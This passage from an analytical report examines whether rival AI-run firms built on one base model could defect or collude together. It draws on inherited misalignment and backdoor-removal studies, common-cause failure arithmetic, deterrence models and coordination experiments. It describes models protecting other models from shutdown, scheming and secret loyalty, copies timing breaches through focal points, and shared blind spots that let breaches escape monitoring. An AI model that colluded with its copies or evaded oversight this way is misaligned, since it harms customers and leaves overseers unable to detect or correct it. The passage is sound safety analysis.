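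RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, may all fail under the same five conditions. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization may also fail if AI systems collude, because both can use one AI system to supervise another. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the standard sequence of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that all three build on. The three are also cheap to apply, which gives competing developers a reason to choose them.

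Suppose two developers rely on human raters, and neither group of raters can tell honest accounts from cleverly falsified ones. Both developers would reward convincing accounts rather than accurate ones. Their models could end up with the same blind spot even if neither model had learned anything from the other.

Some techniques fail under different conditions and could complement each other. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. This could expose a model that feigns good behaviour, but would not help if the debaters colluded. Representation engineering adjusts the internal patterns associated with traits such as honesty. Collusion does not affect it, but a model that had learned early to feign good behaviour might defeat it. Both techniques still depend on good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations, as do all the others except Scientist AI,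 a proposed system that would answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is based on argument rather than experiment. They also considered several techniques protecting one system, not the products of competing developers. Two models that may fail under the same condition will not necessarily fail in the same case or at the same time. One of the conditions does have experimental support, however, since emergent misalignment has appeared in models from several developers.

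### What firms can change

Firms can undo some of what they inherit. When Askin and colleagues retrained their misaligned models on good answers from a single category, misalignment usually fell to near zero, whichever task had caused it. Other methods do less. In the Llama experiment with risky financial data, adjusting the model's internal activity toward honesty lowered the share of misaligned answers from 40.7% to 20.8% at best.

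A firm may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing what it is. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a defence in which the firm installs a second, harmless backdoor and then trains the model to ignore it, hoping this also removes the unknown one. In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second erased almost all of the rest. When an attacker had installed several backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36%. Tan and colleagues also designed a defence, which a firm applies to an open-weight model before fine-tuning it. On four base models, it reduced the success rate of their attack from 67–89% to 18–31%.

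Most of these repairs require access to the model's parameters. Unless the developer offers a fine-tuning service, a firm that rents a model through an API can change only the model's instructions and tools, and depends on the developer for any repair to the parameters. The firm also needs a reason to look for a problem. Askin and colleagues knew their models were misaligned because they had made them that way, but a firm whose agent handles routine work well may never test how it would respond to an unusual opportunity to defect.

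### Long-run goals

The evidence for inheritance is weakest for goals that would lead agents in rival firms to want the same thing. A goal such as "raise my firm's profit" is agent-relative because it refers to the agent's own firm, so copies of a model with this goal will compete if they work for different firms. An agent-neutral goal is about how the world should be, so copies that share one have reason to help each other. The traits researchers have passed between models so far are mostly simple preferences and habits, such as liking owls or cheating at chess. If several firms' agents inherited a tendency to cheat, the firms might all defect at once, but their agents could just as easily cheat one another.

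Dubiński and colleagues were ultimately concerned with more complex traits, such as scheming, in which a model behaves well in many situations but has goals beyond its current task, and secret loyalty, in which it quietly favours a particular person or government. They studied simpler behaviours because these traits are hard to produce and measure reliably. No published study appears to have shown that a base model can give agents in different firms a lasting agent-neutral goal, or that such a goal would survive separate fine-tuning by competing firms. Researchers could test this by implanting such a goal in one model, having separate teams train copies of it for rival firms, and running the firms in a long simulation to see whether the agents gave up their own firm's profit to help each other.

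## How correlation changes the odds of an unpunished breach

Nobody knows how likely a base model is to make the firms that run on it defect together, but simple arithmetic can show how much that likelihood matters. The probabilities and payoffs in the examples about firms are illustrations, not estimates.

### The common-cause model

Suppose five competing AI-run firms each have a 0.05 probability of defecting in a given year. If they decide independently, the probability that all five defect in the same year is 0.05⁵, or about 0.0000003, which is about once in three million years.

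Engineers don't trust the same calculation for a power plant's backup pumps, because one flood or design fault can stop every pump. They call this a common-cause failure. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a failure of two or more components together, through a shared cause and a "coupling mechanism" that links them. If several firms defected because of a flaw in their base model, the flaw would be the shared cause, and their dependence on the same developer would be the coupling mechanism.

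Shorthill and colleagues adapted the 1970s beta-factor model to software in control systems. In this model, a fraction β of each component's probability of failure, p, comes from a cause that affects every component at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect each one separately. For the five firms, β is the share of each firm's risk of defecting that comes from the shared foundation model.

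Let β be one fifth. The shared cause then occurs with probability βp = 0.01, and when it does, all five firms defect. In other years each firm defects for its own reasons with a probability s of about 0.0404, which keeps its total risk at 0.05. The probability that all five defect is

βp + (1 − βp)s⁵ ≈ 0.01.

This is about 32,000 times the figure for independent firms, and almost all of it comes from the first term. Adding firms does not lower the figure with sharing, which stays at 0.01 with ten firms, while the independent figure falls to about one in ten trillion. Even if only 1% of each firm's risk is shared (β = 0.01), all five defect with probability 0.0005, which is 1,600 times the figure for five independent firms.

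β also has a direct meaning for the argument from rivalry. Suppose that one particular firm has just defected. The chance that all four of its rivals are defecting too, so that no honest firm is left to object, is 0.01/0.05, or 20%. This is β itself. For independent firms, the chance is one in 160,000.

| | Independent | One fifth shared | Half shared | Wholly shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one firm defects | 22.6% | 19.4% | 14.4% | 5% |
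| At least three firms defect | 0.12% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 5% |
| All five firms defect | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Average number of defecting firms | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The model is crude because its shared cause always affects every firm. In practice, some firms' instructions or fine-tuning might prevent the defection. If each firm separately had a one-in-five chance of being unaffected, the shared cause would make all five defect only about a third of the time (0.8⁵), and the probability of joint defection would fall from 0.01 to about 0.003. That is still about 10,000 times the probability if the firms defected independently.

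A single β also combines causes that may behave differently. In nuclear safety, *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) discusses a newer method that builds the causes of failure into the estimate. The equivalent for AI-run firms would be a separate fraction for each cause, such as inherited goals or exploits. Nuclear engineers can also draw on decades of equipment records, but nobody can estimate β for AI-run firms this way because there is no record of them defecting.

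### When sharing a model reduces the risk

The top row of the table falls as sharing increases because five independent firms have five separate chances of a defection each year, while five firms whose risk is wholly shared have only one. The average number of defecting firms stays at 0.25, so sharing concentrates the same number of defections in fewer years.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm one defector can do alone. If a single firm could release a dangerous pathogen, the top row matters, and wholly shared risk (5%) is much better than independent risk (23%). If a breach succeeds only when no rival resists it, the bottom rows matter, and sharing is much worse. If harm were proportional to the number of firms that defected, sharing would not change the expected harm. Sharing raises the expected harm when five firms defecting together would do more than five times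 the damage of one, which is likely if honest firms can contain a lone offender. Hedden and Raghavan have defended monoculture on more general grounds.

Security experts have had a similar argument about human guards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that more guards could make nuclear facilities less secure, partly because each extra guard might be working with terrorists. This is the case in the top row of the table. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted the point but replied that a larger force can also protect itself better. A small force may not have enough people for a two-person rule, under which nobody is ever alone where a single insider could cause a catastrophe. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

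A two-person rule helps only to the extent that the two people are independent. If each guard has a 5% chance of being an insider, the chance that both are insiders is 0.25% when they are independent, 1.2% when a fifth of the risk is shared, and 5% when all of it is shared. In the last case, the second guard adds no protection. An AI-run firm that requires two agents to approve every large payment faces the same problem if both agents run on the same base model.

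### How large a gain reputation can deter

So far the firms have defected with a fixed probability, whatever the consequences. The argument from rivalry is about deterrence, so it also requires an account of when defection is profitable. In a repeated game, a firm that cooperates earns c in every period. A breach brings it a one-time extra gain g. With probability q, somebody notices the breach and punishes it, and the firm then earns only d in every later period. The discount factor D is the value today of one unit of income in the next period. It is less than 1 because firms prefer money sooner and may not survive to collect it later.

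An honest firm's income is worth

c + Dc + D²c + … = c/(1 − D).

A firm that commits one breach can expect

c + g + D[(1 − q)c + qd]/(1 − D).

Honesty pays as long as the first amount is at least as large as the second, which is the case when

g ≤ Dq(c − d)/(1 − D).

The right-hand side is the chance of punishment multiplied by the total income that punishment would take away over all later periods. Reputation can deter a breach only if the gain from it is no larger than this amount. The same limit applies to a firm that plans to breach in every period until somebody catches it.

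With c = 10, d = 2 and D = 0.9, the limit is 72q. If punishment were certain, a breach would be worthwhile only if it brought in more than seven periods' honest income.

Now suppose that the firm has four rivals, that each misses 40% of breaches, and that punishment follows if any of them notices. If the rivals miss breaches independently, all four miss a given breach with probability 0.4⁴, or about 0.026. That makes q about 0.974 and the limit about 70.

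Suppose instead that the four rivals share a blind spot that covers 30% of breaches. Each still misses 40% overall, so it must miss one in seven of the breaches outside the blind spot (0.3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.4). The probability that at least one rival notices is then

q = 0.7 × (1 − (1/7)⁴) ≈ 0.70,

and the limit drops to about 50. Further rivals hardly raise it, because they cannot see into the blind spot either.

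| Number of rivals | Largest gain deterred, independent rivals | Largest gain deterred, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 60 | 49 |
| 4 | 70 | 50 |
| 10 | 72 | 50 |

The first row is the same in both columns because each rival, taken alone, misses 40% of breaches in either case. A regulator who tested the firms' monitoring one firm at a time would find that rate at every firm, and would have to compare which breaches the firms missed to tell which column applied.

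The limit of 50 also assumes that the offender cannot tell whether a planned breach falls inside the blind spot. If it can, reputation deters breaches worth up to about 72 outside the blind spot and none inside it. A firm that runs on the same base model as its rivals can easily check by showing the plan to another copy of the model and seeing whether it objects. The test would be imperfect because the rivals' agents have different instructions and records, but a firm whose rivals used an unfamiliar model could not run it.

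### Larger gains and shorter horizons

More capable agents can raise g, because they can move more money or break into more systems before anyone reacts. This weakens deterrence only if g grows faster than honest income. Suppose g starts at 30 and grows by 20% a year while c and d stay the same. It exceeds the limit of 50 after three years and the limit of 70 after five, so in this example the shared blind spot ends deterrence two years earlier.

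Better monitoring would raise the limit again only if it caught breaches in the blind spot. The limit would stay at about 50 even if rivals caught every breach outside the blind spot. If the developer released a new version of the model that shrank the blind spot from 30% of breaches to 10%, the limit would rise to about 65 for every firm that adopted it.

The discount factor, D, matters as much as detection. If D falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the limit falls from 72q to 32q. A crisis that threatens every firm's future would lower D for all of them at once, and so might a legal order withdrawing the model they depend on. Defection might then become profitable for several firms in the same month, even if they shared no disposition to defect, much as in Christiano's story.

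Joint defection also lowers q. If only rivals punish breaches, and all of them defect along with the offender a fifth of the time, at least one rival is honest 80% of the time. When the rivals also share the 30% blind spot, q is at most 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the limit falls to about 40. Customers, courts and regulators can raise q again, provided their own AI systems don't have the same weaknesses.

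### When a breach ends the game

The formula assumes that a firm that gets away with a breach goes back to earning c, and that rivals who discover the breach later can still reduce its income to d. Neither assumption holds if the breach gives the firm lasting control over those rivals. In that case, only the chance that somebody blocks the breach while it is under way can deter the firm.

Let b be that chance, and let W be the total value of success to the offender. With the same payoffs as before, honest business is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 in total. An offender that a rival blocks earns 2 per period, worth 20 in total. Honesty pays when

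100 ≥ (1 − b)W + 20b,

or, rearranged, when

W ≤ (100 − 20b)/(1 − b).

Suppose each of four rivals would block 60% of such breaches, the rate at which they noticed ordinary ones. If they act independently, b is 0.974, and they can deter the firm from pursuing prizes worth up to about 3,100. If they share the 30% blind spot, b is 0.70, and they can deter it only from pursuing prizes worth up to about 290.

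Sharing a blind spot therefore removes about 30% of the deterrent in the repeated game, and more than 90% of it when a breach ends the game. The number of rivals also matters far more in the second case. Ten independent rivals could deter a breach for a prize worth up to about 760,000, because each additional rival cuts the chance of success by 60%. Ten rivals that share the blind spot could deter a breach only if the prize were worth no more than about 290. An agent that hoped to take over a whole industry would probably value success at far more than three times its honest income, so rivals with a shared blind spot could not be relied on to deter it.

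These numbers overstate the rivals' ability to block a breach in one respect. Blocking a breach in progress is harder than noticing it, since the rival must also have the means to intervene and be willing to accept the resulting losses.

### The effective number of firms

It would be convenient to reduce all this to one number, the number of independent firms that a group of correlated ones is worth. The average reading of n correlated monitors has, as before, an error variance of σ²(r + (1 − r)/n). Setting this equal to σ²/n_eff, the figure for n_eff independent monitors, gives

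n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

The effective number is n when r is 0 and 1 when r is 1. As n grows, it approaches a ceiling of 1/r. The formula comes from survey statistics, where it is known as the Kish effective sample size. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) uses it to calculate that a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families was worth about 2.2 independent judges.

In the example where a fifth of the risk is shared, the correlation between any two firms' defections is about 0.19. Five firms are then equivalent to about 2.8 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to about 5.0. Adding more firms never raises the equivalent number above about 5.2.

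The effective number describes how reliable an average or a poll of the firms would be, but it is a poor guide to the chance that they all defect. If five firms behaved like 2.8 independent ones, that chance would be about 0.05^2.8, or 0.0002. Under the common-cause model, it is 0.01, about 50 times as high.

Groups with the same effective number can also differ greatly in the chance that every firm defects. Suppose that two of the five firms always act alike and the other three act independently. One of the ten pairs has a correlation of 1 and the rest have zero, so the average is 0.1 and the effective number is 3.6. All five defect with probability 0.05⁴, or about 0.000006. If a common cause instead gave every pair a correlation of 0.1, the effective number would still be 3.6, but all five would defect with probability 0.005. That is about 800 times as likely, because the common cause can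 make all five firms defect at once.

The formula also counts firms equally, although a large bank can do more to stop a breach than a small shop. And r depends on which cases the researcher counts. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* that AI-written programs failed together even more in unusual cases, so a correlation measured on everyday work may be too low for those cases.

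### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers once hoped to get reliable programs by having several teams write the same program independently. With this method, called N-version programming, the computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. The approach attracted designers of safety-critical systems. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red whenever its two programs disagreed.

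The classic test of the assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for an anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, under instructions not to discuss the project. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

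Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 that their individual failure rates would produce if failures were independent. The gap was far wider for larger groups. Three or more programs failed together on 704 tests, whereas the published failure rates imply an expected 0.5 of the million tests under independence. Eight programs failed at once on two tests.

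In the same data, correlation had the benefit of reducing the number of tests on which at least one program failed. There were 16,461 such tests, whereas independent programs with the same failure rates would have produced about 18,800.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found appeared in more than one program, and in their preliminary analysis every common fault appeared in programs from both universities. Some students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical methods, not the specification, which an earlier experiment had tested. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been hardest.

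However, programs with the same fault did not always fail together. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is unsafe on a computer with limited precision. Each failed between 71 and 206 times because of this, but two or more of them failed on the same test only eight times. The rest of each program's code determined when the fault caused a failure. Similarly, firms that share a base model might fail in different cases if they give it different instructions and tools.

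Supporters of N-version programming attacked the paper. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what the experiment had done. They had written in the original paper that the result might not extend to other programs, and that several versions might still be more reliable than one, though less reliable than they would be if they failed independently.

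In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs drew the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes a different circle.

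Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. One program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and voting removed its errors whenever the other two programs in its group were right. But voting could not correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared, and the worst groups still failed on 419 tests.

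A single honest and attentive competitor may be enough to expose a breach, whereas a vote goes wrong when a majority is wrong. This difference favours the argument from rivalry. On each of the million tests in the 1986 experiment, at least 19 of the 27 programs were right, so no failure would have gone unnoticed if one correct program could have raised an alarm that everybody believed. But on more than 16,000 tests at least one program was wrong, so trusting any dissenter would also have produced many false alarms. Competitors have a further reason to raise false alarms, since an accusation can damage a rival. Regulators may therefore wait until several firms complain, and the more complaints they require, the more correlation between the firms matters.

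The students' programs were far from independent even though the students had no model in common. Managers of competing human-run firms also read the same textbooks and hire from the same schools, so AI-run firms should be compared with human-run firms rather than with independent ones. If β were already 0.05 for human-run firms, all five would defect with probability 0.0025. Replacing the managers with agents on one base model and raising β to 0.2 would make joint defection four times as likely, rather than the 32,000 times obtained by assuming that human-run firms are independent.

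## How copies of one model can act together

In the common-cause model, a shared cause makes every firm defect at once, but the model does not specify what would happen inside the firms. Copies of a base model could all take the same step because they face the same situation, without considering each other. They could also reason about each other, with each copy concluding that the others will choose as it does. Or they could exchange messages and agree on a plan. A ban on contact between rival firms would prevent only the exchange of messages.

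### The same reaction to the same situation

Suppose a fault in a payment network lets shops charge customers twice for a few hours with little risk of discovery. If a base model is disposed to exploit such faults, agents built on it may do so at every shop on the network, even if none of them knows that the others exist. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes the same kind of correlation among voters. He imagines one county in New Hampshire and another in California that keep producing similar election results. Neither county influences the other, but their voters are alike, so they respond to the same pressures in the same way.

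Copies don't always respond identically, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. They act together more often when the model is more strongly disposed to take an opportunity. If it takes the opportunity 95% of the time, five copies in the same position will all take it 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If it does so half the time, all five will take it only 3% of the time (0.5⁵). The firms' instructions and records also differ, so some copies may not encounter the same opportunity.

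The copies also have to act at about the same time, because honest firms can respond to each breach if the breaches are months apart. An event that reaches every firm on the same day, such as an outage or a legal order, could synchronize the copies without any plan.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Suppose two AI-run firms have both cheated their customers, and each has evidence against the other. If both stay silent, both keep their profits. If only one reports the other, it gets lenient treatment and takes over its rival's customers. If both report, both pay penalties. The payoffs below are the ones Hofstadter used, with the firm's payoff first and its rival's second.

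| | Rival stays silent | Rival reports |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays silent | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Firm reports | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered the game in 1950 and Albert Tucker named it, as Hofstadter recounts in *The Prisoner’s Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983). Each firm does better by reporting, whatever its rival does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so the standard advice is to report. Both firms then get 1, although both would have got 3 by staying silent. Game theorists call silence "cooperation" and reporting "defection" because the terms describe how the players treat each other. Reporting is the better outcome for the firms' customers, and the argument from rivalry depends on it.

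Hofstadter thought that the standard advice was wrong for players who reason alike. In 1983 he sent the game to 20 friends, each of whom made a single choice that counted against all 19 others. Everyone would get $57 if they all cooperated and $19 if they all defected. He argued that if the game has a rational answer, every rational player will reach it, just as two students working separately will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Rational players must therefore all cooperate or all defect, and cooperation pays more. Hofstadter called players who reason this way superrational.

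Few of his friends cooperated. Five of the first seven replies he recounts were defections, and one of the two cooperators had tossed a coin to decide. Sidney Nagel, who defected with regret, explained that his choice would not affect anybody else's, so he might as well treat the other choices as fixed.

Copies of a model are much more alike than Hofstadter's friends, and his argument doesn't require them to be identical. Let p be the probability that the rival makes the same choice as the firm, whichever choice that is. A firm that treats its own choice as evidence about its rival's expects 3p from staying silent and p + 5(1 − p) from reporting. Silence is better when

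3p > 5 − 4p,

which means when p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Causal decision theorists reject this calculation because they think a choice should be judged by its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* discusses a prisoner's dilemma between "psychological twins", who think alike and know it. One twin's silence is good evidence that the other will be silent too, but it doesn't cause the other's silence. On this view, the firm should use the probability s that its rival stays silent, which is the same whatever the firm does. Silence is then worth 3s, and reporting 5s + (1 − s) = 1 + 4s. Reporting is better by 1 + s, however alike the two agents are. Nagel had given the same argument.

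The dispute is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The contents are fixed, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking one. Yet people who take only the closed box usually leave with the million. Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978, and David Lewis in 1979, pointed out that each twin in the prisoner's dilemma faces a Newcomb problem, with the other twin's choice in place of the prediction.

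The most common objection to causal decision theory is that people who follow it end up poorer in cases like Newcomb's problem. Its defenders reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual situation that rewards irrational choices. Some of them accept that it would be rational, before the prediction is made, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational when the time comes to choose.

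This last point may matter more for AI-run firms than the dispute itself, because when two rival firms use the same model, the developer's training causally influences both firms' choices. The developer could train the model to stay silent about other copies or to report them. A causal decision theorist could accept that either kind of training would shape what both firms do, even if the copies never reason about each other.

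An agent that reasoned about its copies would need to know whether its rival ran on the same model, which vendors often don't disclose. It would also need to know how far the rival's instructions had changed the model's behaviour. Two agents that share a base model may still decide differently if one is told to protect its firm's reputation and the other to cut costs.

### Agent-relative and agent-neutral goals

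The calculations so far assume that each agent has an agent-relative goal, its own firm's payoff. When two such copies bid for the same contract, one can win only if the other loses. Being alike gives them no reason to go easy on each other, just as two copies of a chess program play as hard against each other as against any other opponent.

Now suppose the copies share an agent-neutral goal, such as wanting AI systems to control as much money as possible, whichever firm holds it. Each then values the two firms' combined payoff, which is 6 if both stay silent, 5 if one reports and 2 if both report. Silence is now better whatever the other copy does, so a causal decision theorist would stay silent too. The copies would not need to trust each other or even know that they were copies.

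An agent-neutral goal can also protect the public. If both copies wanted customers to be treated honestly, neither would have cheated, and each would have a reason to report any firm that did. An agent-neutral goal puts the copies on the same side, but whether that is good for anyone else depends on the content of the goal.

Real agents might, for example, combine a profit goal from their instructions with some concern for other AI systems from their base model. Suppose an agent values each unit of its rival's income at a fraction w of a unit of its own firm's income. With the same payoffs, regardless of what the rival does, the agent does better to report when w is below 1/4 and to stay silent when w is above 2/3. Between those values, it does best by choosing the opposite of what its rival chooses. A weak concern for other copies would therefore not be enough to make silence the better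 choice in this game.

Sharing a model does not by itself give firms a common goal. Copies with agent-relative goals, such as maximizing their own firm's profit, can still cooperate when both profit, as pricing agents do when they keep prices high, but agents built on different models can do the same. An agent that gave up its own firm's profit to benefit another, with no prospect of repayment, would be evidence of a shared agent-neutral goal. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which models protected another model from shutdown, but those models were not running rival firms.

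### Matching and differing without communication

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurements of how copies coordinate. The researchers gave 16 language models and 301 people 12 open-ended requests, such as to name a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. One group of people only had to give a valid answer. A second group could win a $1 bonus only by giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and a third only by giving a different one. The models were tested in all three conditions, with instructions that merely mentioned a reward in place of the bonus. Each model answered each request 50 times per condition, with no memory of its earlier answers.

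The researchers measured the agreement rate, which is the chance that two randomly chosen answers match. If one model gives answer i with probability aᵢ and another gives it with probability bᵢ, their agreement rate is

Σ aᵢbᵢ.

A model that names Paris 80% of the time and Tokyo 20% of the time gives the same answer as its copy 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

| | People | Copies of one model | Different models |
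|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Reward for differing | 3.5% | 27% | 9% |

The 58% in the first row comes from reacting alike, since those instructions gave the models no reason to consider a partner. The rise to 72% comes from adjusting to the incentive. For example, the number 1 made up only 5.8% of the models' answers when they could name any positive number, but 78.8% when they had to match. They were not just repeating their usual answer, since 1 was not their most common choice when they could name any number. The number 1 is an example of what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, an option that stands out enough for people to expect each other to choose it.

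Rivals that share a model could use a focal point to time a breach. If each would gain from defecting only when the others did, they would need a moment that stood out to all of them, such as a market crash or the withdrawal of a major model. Nobody has tested this, and a breach could put a firm out of business, whereas a model risks nothing by naming the same number as another.

Individual models varied widely around the averages. Copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 85% of the time when they had to match and 12% when they had to differ. Copies of Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, agreed 92% to 93% of the time in every condition, so the incentive made almost no difference. For two versions of Claude, copies of the same version agreed slightly less often when rewarded for matching than when they answered freely. Models that write out their reasoning before answering were better than the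 others at differing, but no better at matching.

Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy changed their choices little on average. It raised agreement by 1.7 percentage points when they had to match and lowered it by 2.0 points when they had to differ, and neither change was statistically significant. For most models, being told about the copy had much less effect than being paired with one, although models that don't reason before answering became significantly better at differing. In their written reasoning, models that were told mentioned focal points more often when matching and random choice more often when differing.

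These results don't show whether copies would stay silent in a prisoner's dilemma. In a matching game both players want the same thing, so neither is tempted to exploit the other. A test of superrational reasoning would have to include that temptation and compare agents that knew they faced a copy with agents that did not.

Copies' poor results at choosing differently may matter as much for rivalry as their good results at choosing the same thing. Five firms that can each check only one part of a competitor's accounts will find more if they check different parts, but copies of one model may keep choosing the same part. Hofstadter invented an extreme version of this problem, in which 20 people can each send a telegram and the sender wins $1 billion only if nobody else sends one. If the players always make the same choice, nobody can win. The best strategy they can share is for each to send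 a telegram independently with a probability of 1/20, in which case exactly one of them sends one about 38% of the time. A breach that can succeed for only one firm, such as seizing a payment network, could fail for identical agents in the same way, because they would all attempt it and get in each other's way.

Researchers can make copies differ more, at least in simple tasks. When Ballestero and colleagues had each model list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time. Giving the models the ages, jobs and other traits of real participants also made their answers more varied, but they still differed less than people did. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, seemed to help slightly, though the effect was not statistically significant.

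In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their main comparison used seven models from three families and shuffled the order of the options. When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. The models did better when their partners came from the same model family.

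The two studies used different tasks, which may explain much of the gap. An agent that falls back on choosing the first option will match its copy only if both see the options in the same order. In Aharon and colleagues' tests, one model often wrote a long analysis and then chose the first option anyway, even though the list was shuffled. Giving it more time to reason did not reliably help, which fits Ballestero and colleagues' finding that reasoning models were no better at matching. Firms that present the same decision to their agents in different formats may unintentionally reduce some of the agreement between them.

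A small change in instructions could also restore coordination. When Aharon and colleagues asked the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to people, the mixed group matched or surpassed the human results on both sets of questions. Firms' agents may therefore still coordinate when they use different base models, if they receive similar instructions.

The same researchers also tested a game with conflicting interests, in which two players divide disks on a board without communicating. If both assign a disk to the same player, that player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. When playing against recorded human choices, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a simple strategy that gives each disk to the nearest player. Agents can evidently agree on how to divide gains without communicating, even when each would like more, although in this game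 their agreement doesn't harm a third player.

### Drexler's case against collusion

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that people could get reliable answers from superintelligent systems they do not trust by making the systems check each other, provided that the arrangement makes collusion difficult. Drexler disputes the view of some researchers that AI systems could collude even if they were rivals and had nothing in common but intelligence. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) repeats the argument. The table lists his conditions, and the last column applies them to competing firms that use the same base model.

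| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Competing firms on one base model |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Depends on the market |
| Collusion works even if some refuse | One refusal is enough to ruin it | Depends on whether one honest firm can stop the breach |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Similar training, but opposed goals if each agent wants profit for its own firm |
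| Free communication | Few, restricted channels | Firms can contact each other and watch each other's public actions |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that are hard to observe | Firms meet repeatedly, and many prices are public |
| Everyone knows that these conditions hold | Participants lack this knowledge | Firms often don't know which model a rival uses |

Drexler thinks good engineering favours the conditions in the middle column. A designer who wants a reliable plan will ask several different systems for proposals and several others for criticism, and any one critic might expose a deception. The designer can also limit what each system knows and which others it can contact. The model itself can be fixed and keep no memory of earlier tasks.

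Nobody designs a market to meet Drexler's conditions. Each firm chooses the model that works best for it, even if every competitor has chosen the same one, and gives its agent memory and access to the outside world because it needs them. Drexler's argument therefore supports competition among AI-run firms only as far as the market happens to meet his conditions or a regulator imposes them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, rejected the proposal in an online exchange with Drexler. He wrote that if 20 systems much smarter than people would all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, it would be arrogant to think that people could make them choose betrayal. Without needing a clever plot, each system could consider the range of systems it might be facing and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in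 return. Their goals could differ, as long as they were not direct opposites, because cooperation would leave all of them with more to share. People would be left out because they could not predict the systems well enough to make the same kind of bargain.

Drexler replied that researchers had dismissed promising safety methods because of this worry, and that to justify this they needed something like a theorem rather than general claims about "smart entities". Yudkowsky said that nobody should expect a formal proof, since some possible group of 20 superintelligences would certainly include a defector. He accepted that people might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but asked how such systems would prevent a disaster when stronger ones arrived six months later. Drexler answered that systems with limited tasks could still excel at engineering, planning and simulated attacks, and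 that people could use them to build defences before any dangerous system could act. Yudkowsky thought it safer to build one system that never thought about other minds than a group of systems trained to detect each other's deceptions.

The disagreement depends partly on what information the systems have about each other. Yudkowsky's bargain requires each system to predict how the others will respond to a system of its kind, while Drexler's designs withhold the information needed for that prediction. A shared base model weakens Drexler's position, because an agent can learn a good deal about a copy by examining its own responses. This doesn't show whether the copies' goals would favour cooperation, and Ballestero and colleagues found little sign that current models make much use of the information.

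Drexler also wants many critics, any one of which can disrupt the collusion. As in the common-cause model, extra critics would add little if they were copies that all stayed silent for the same reason.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

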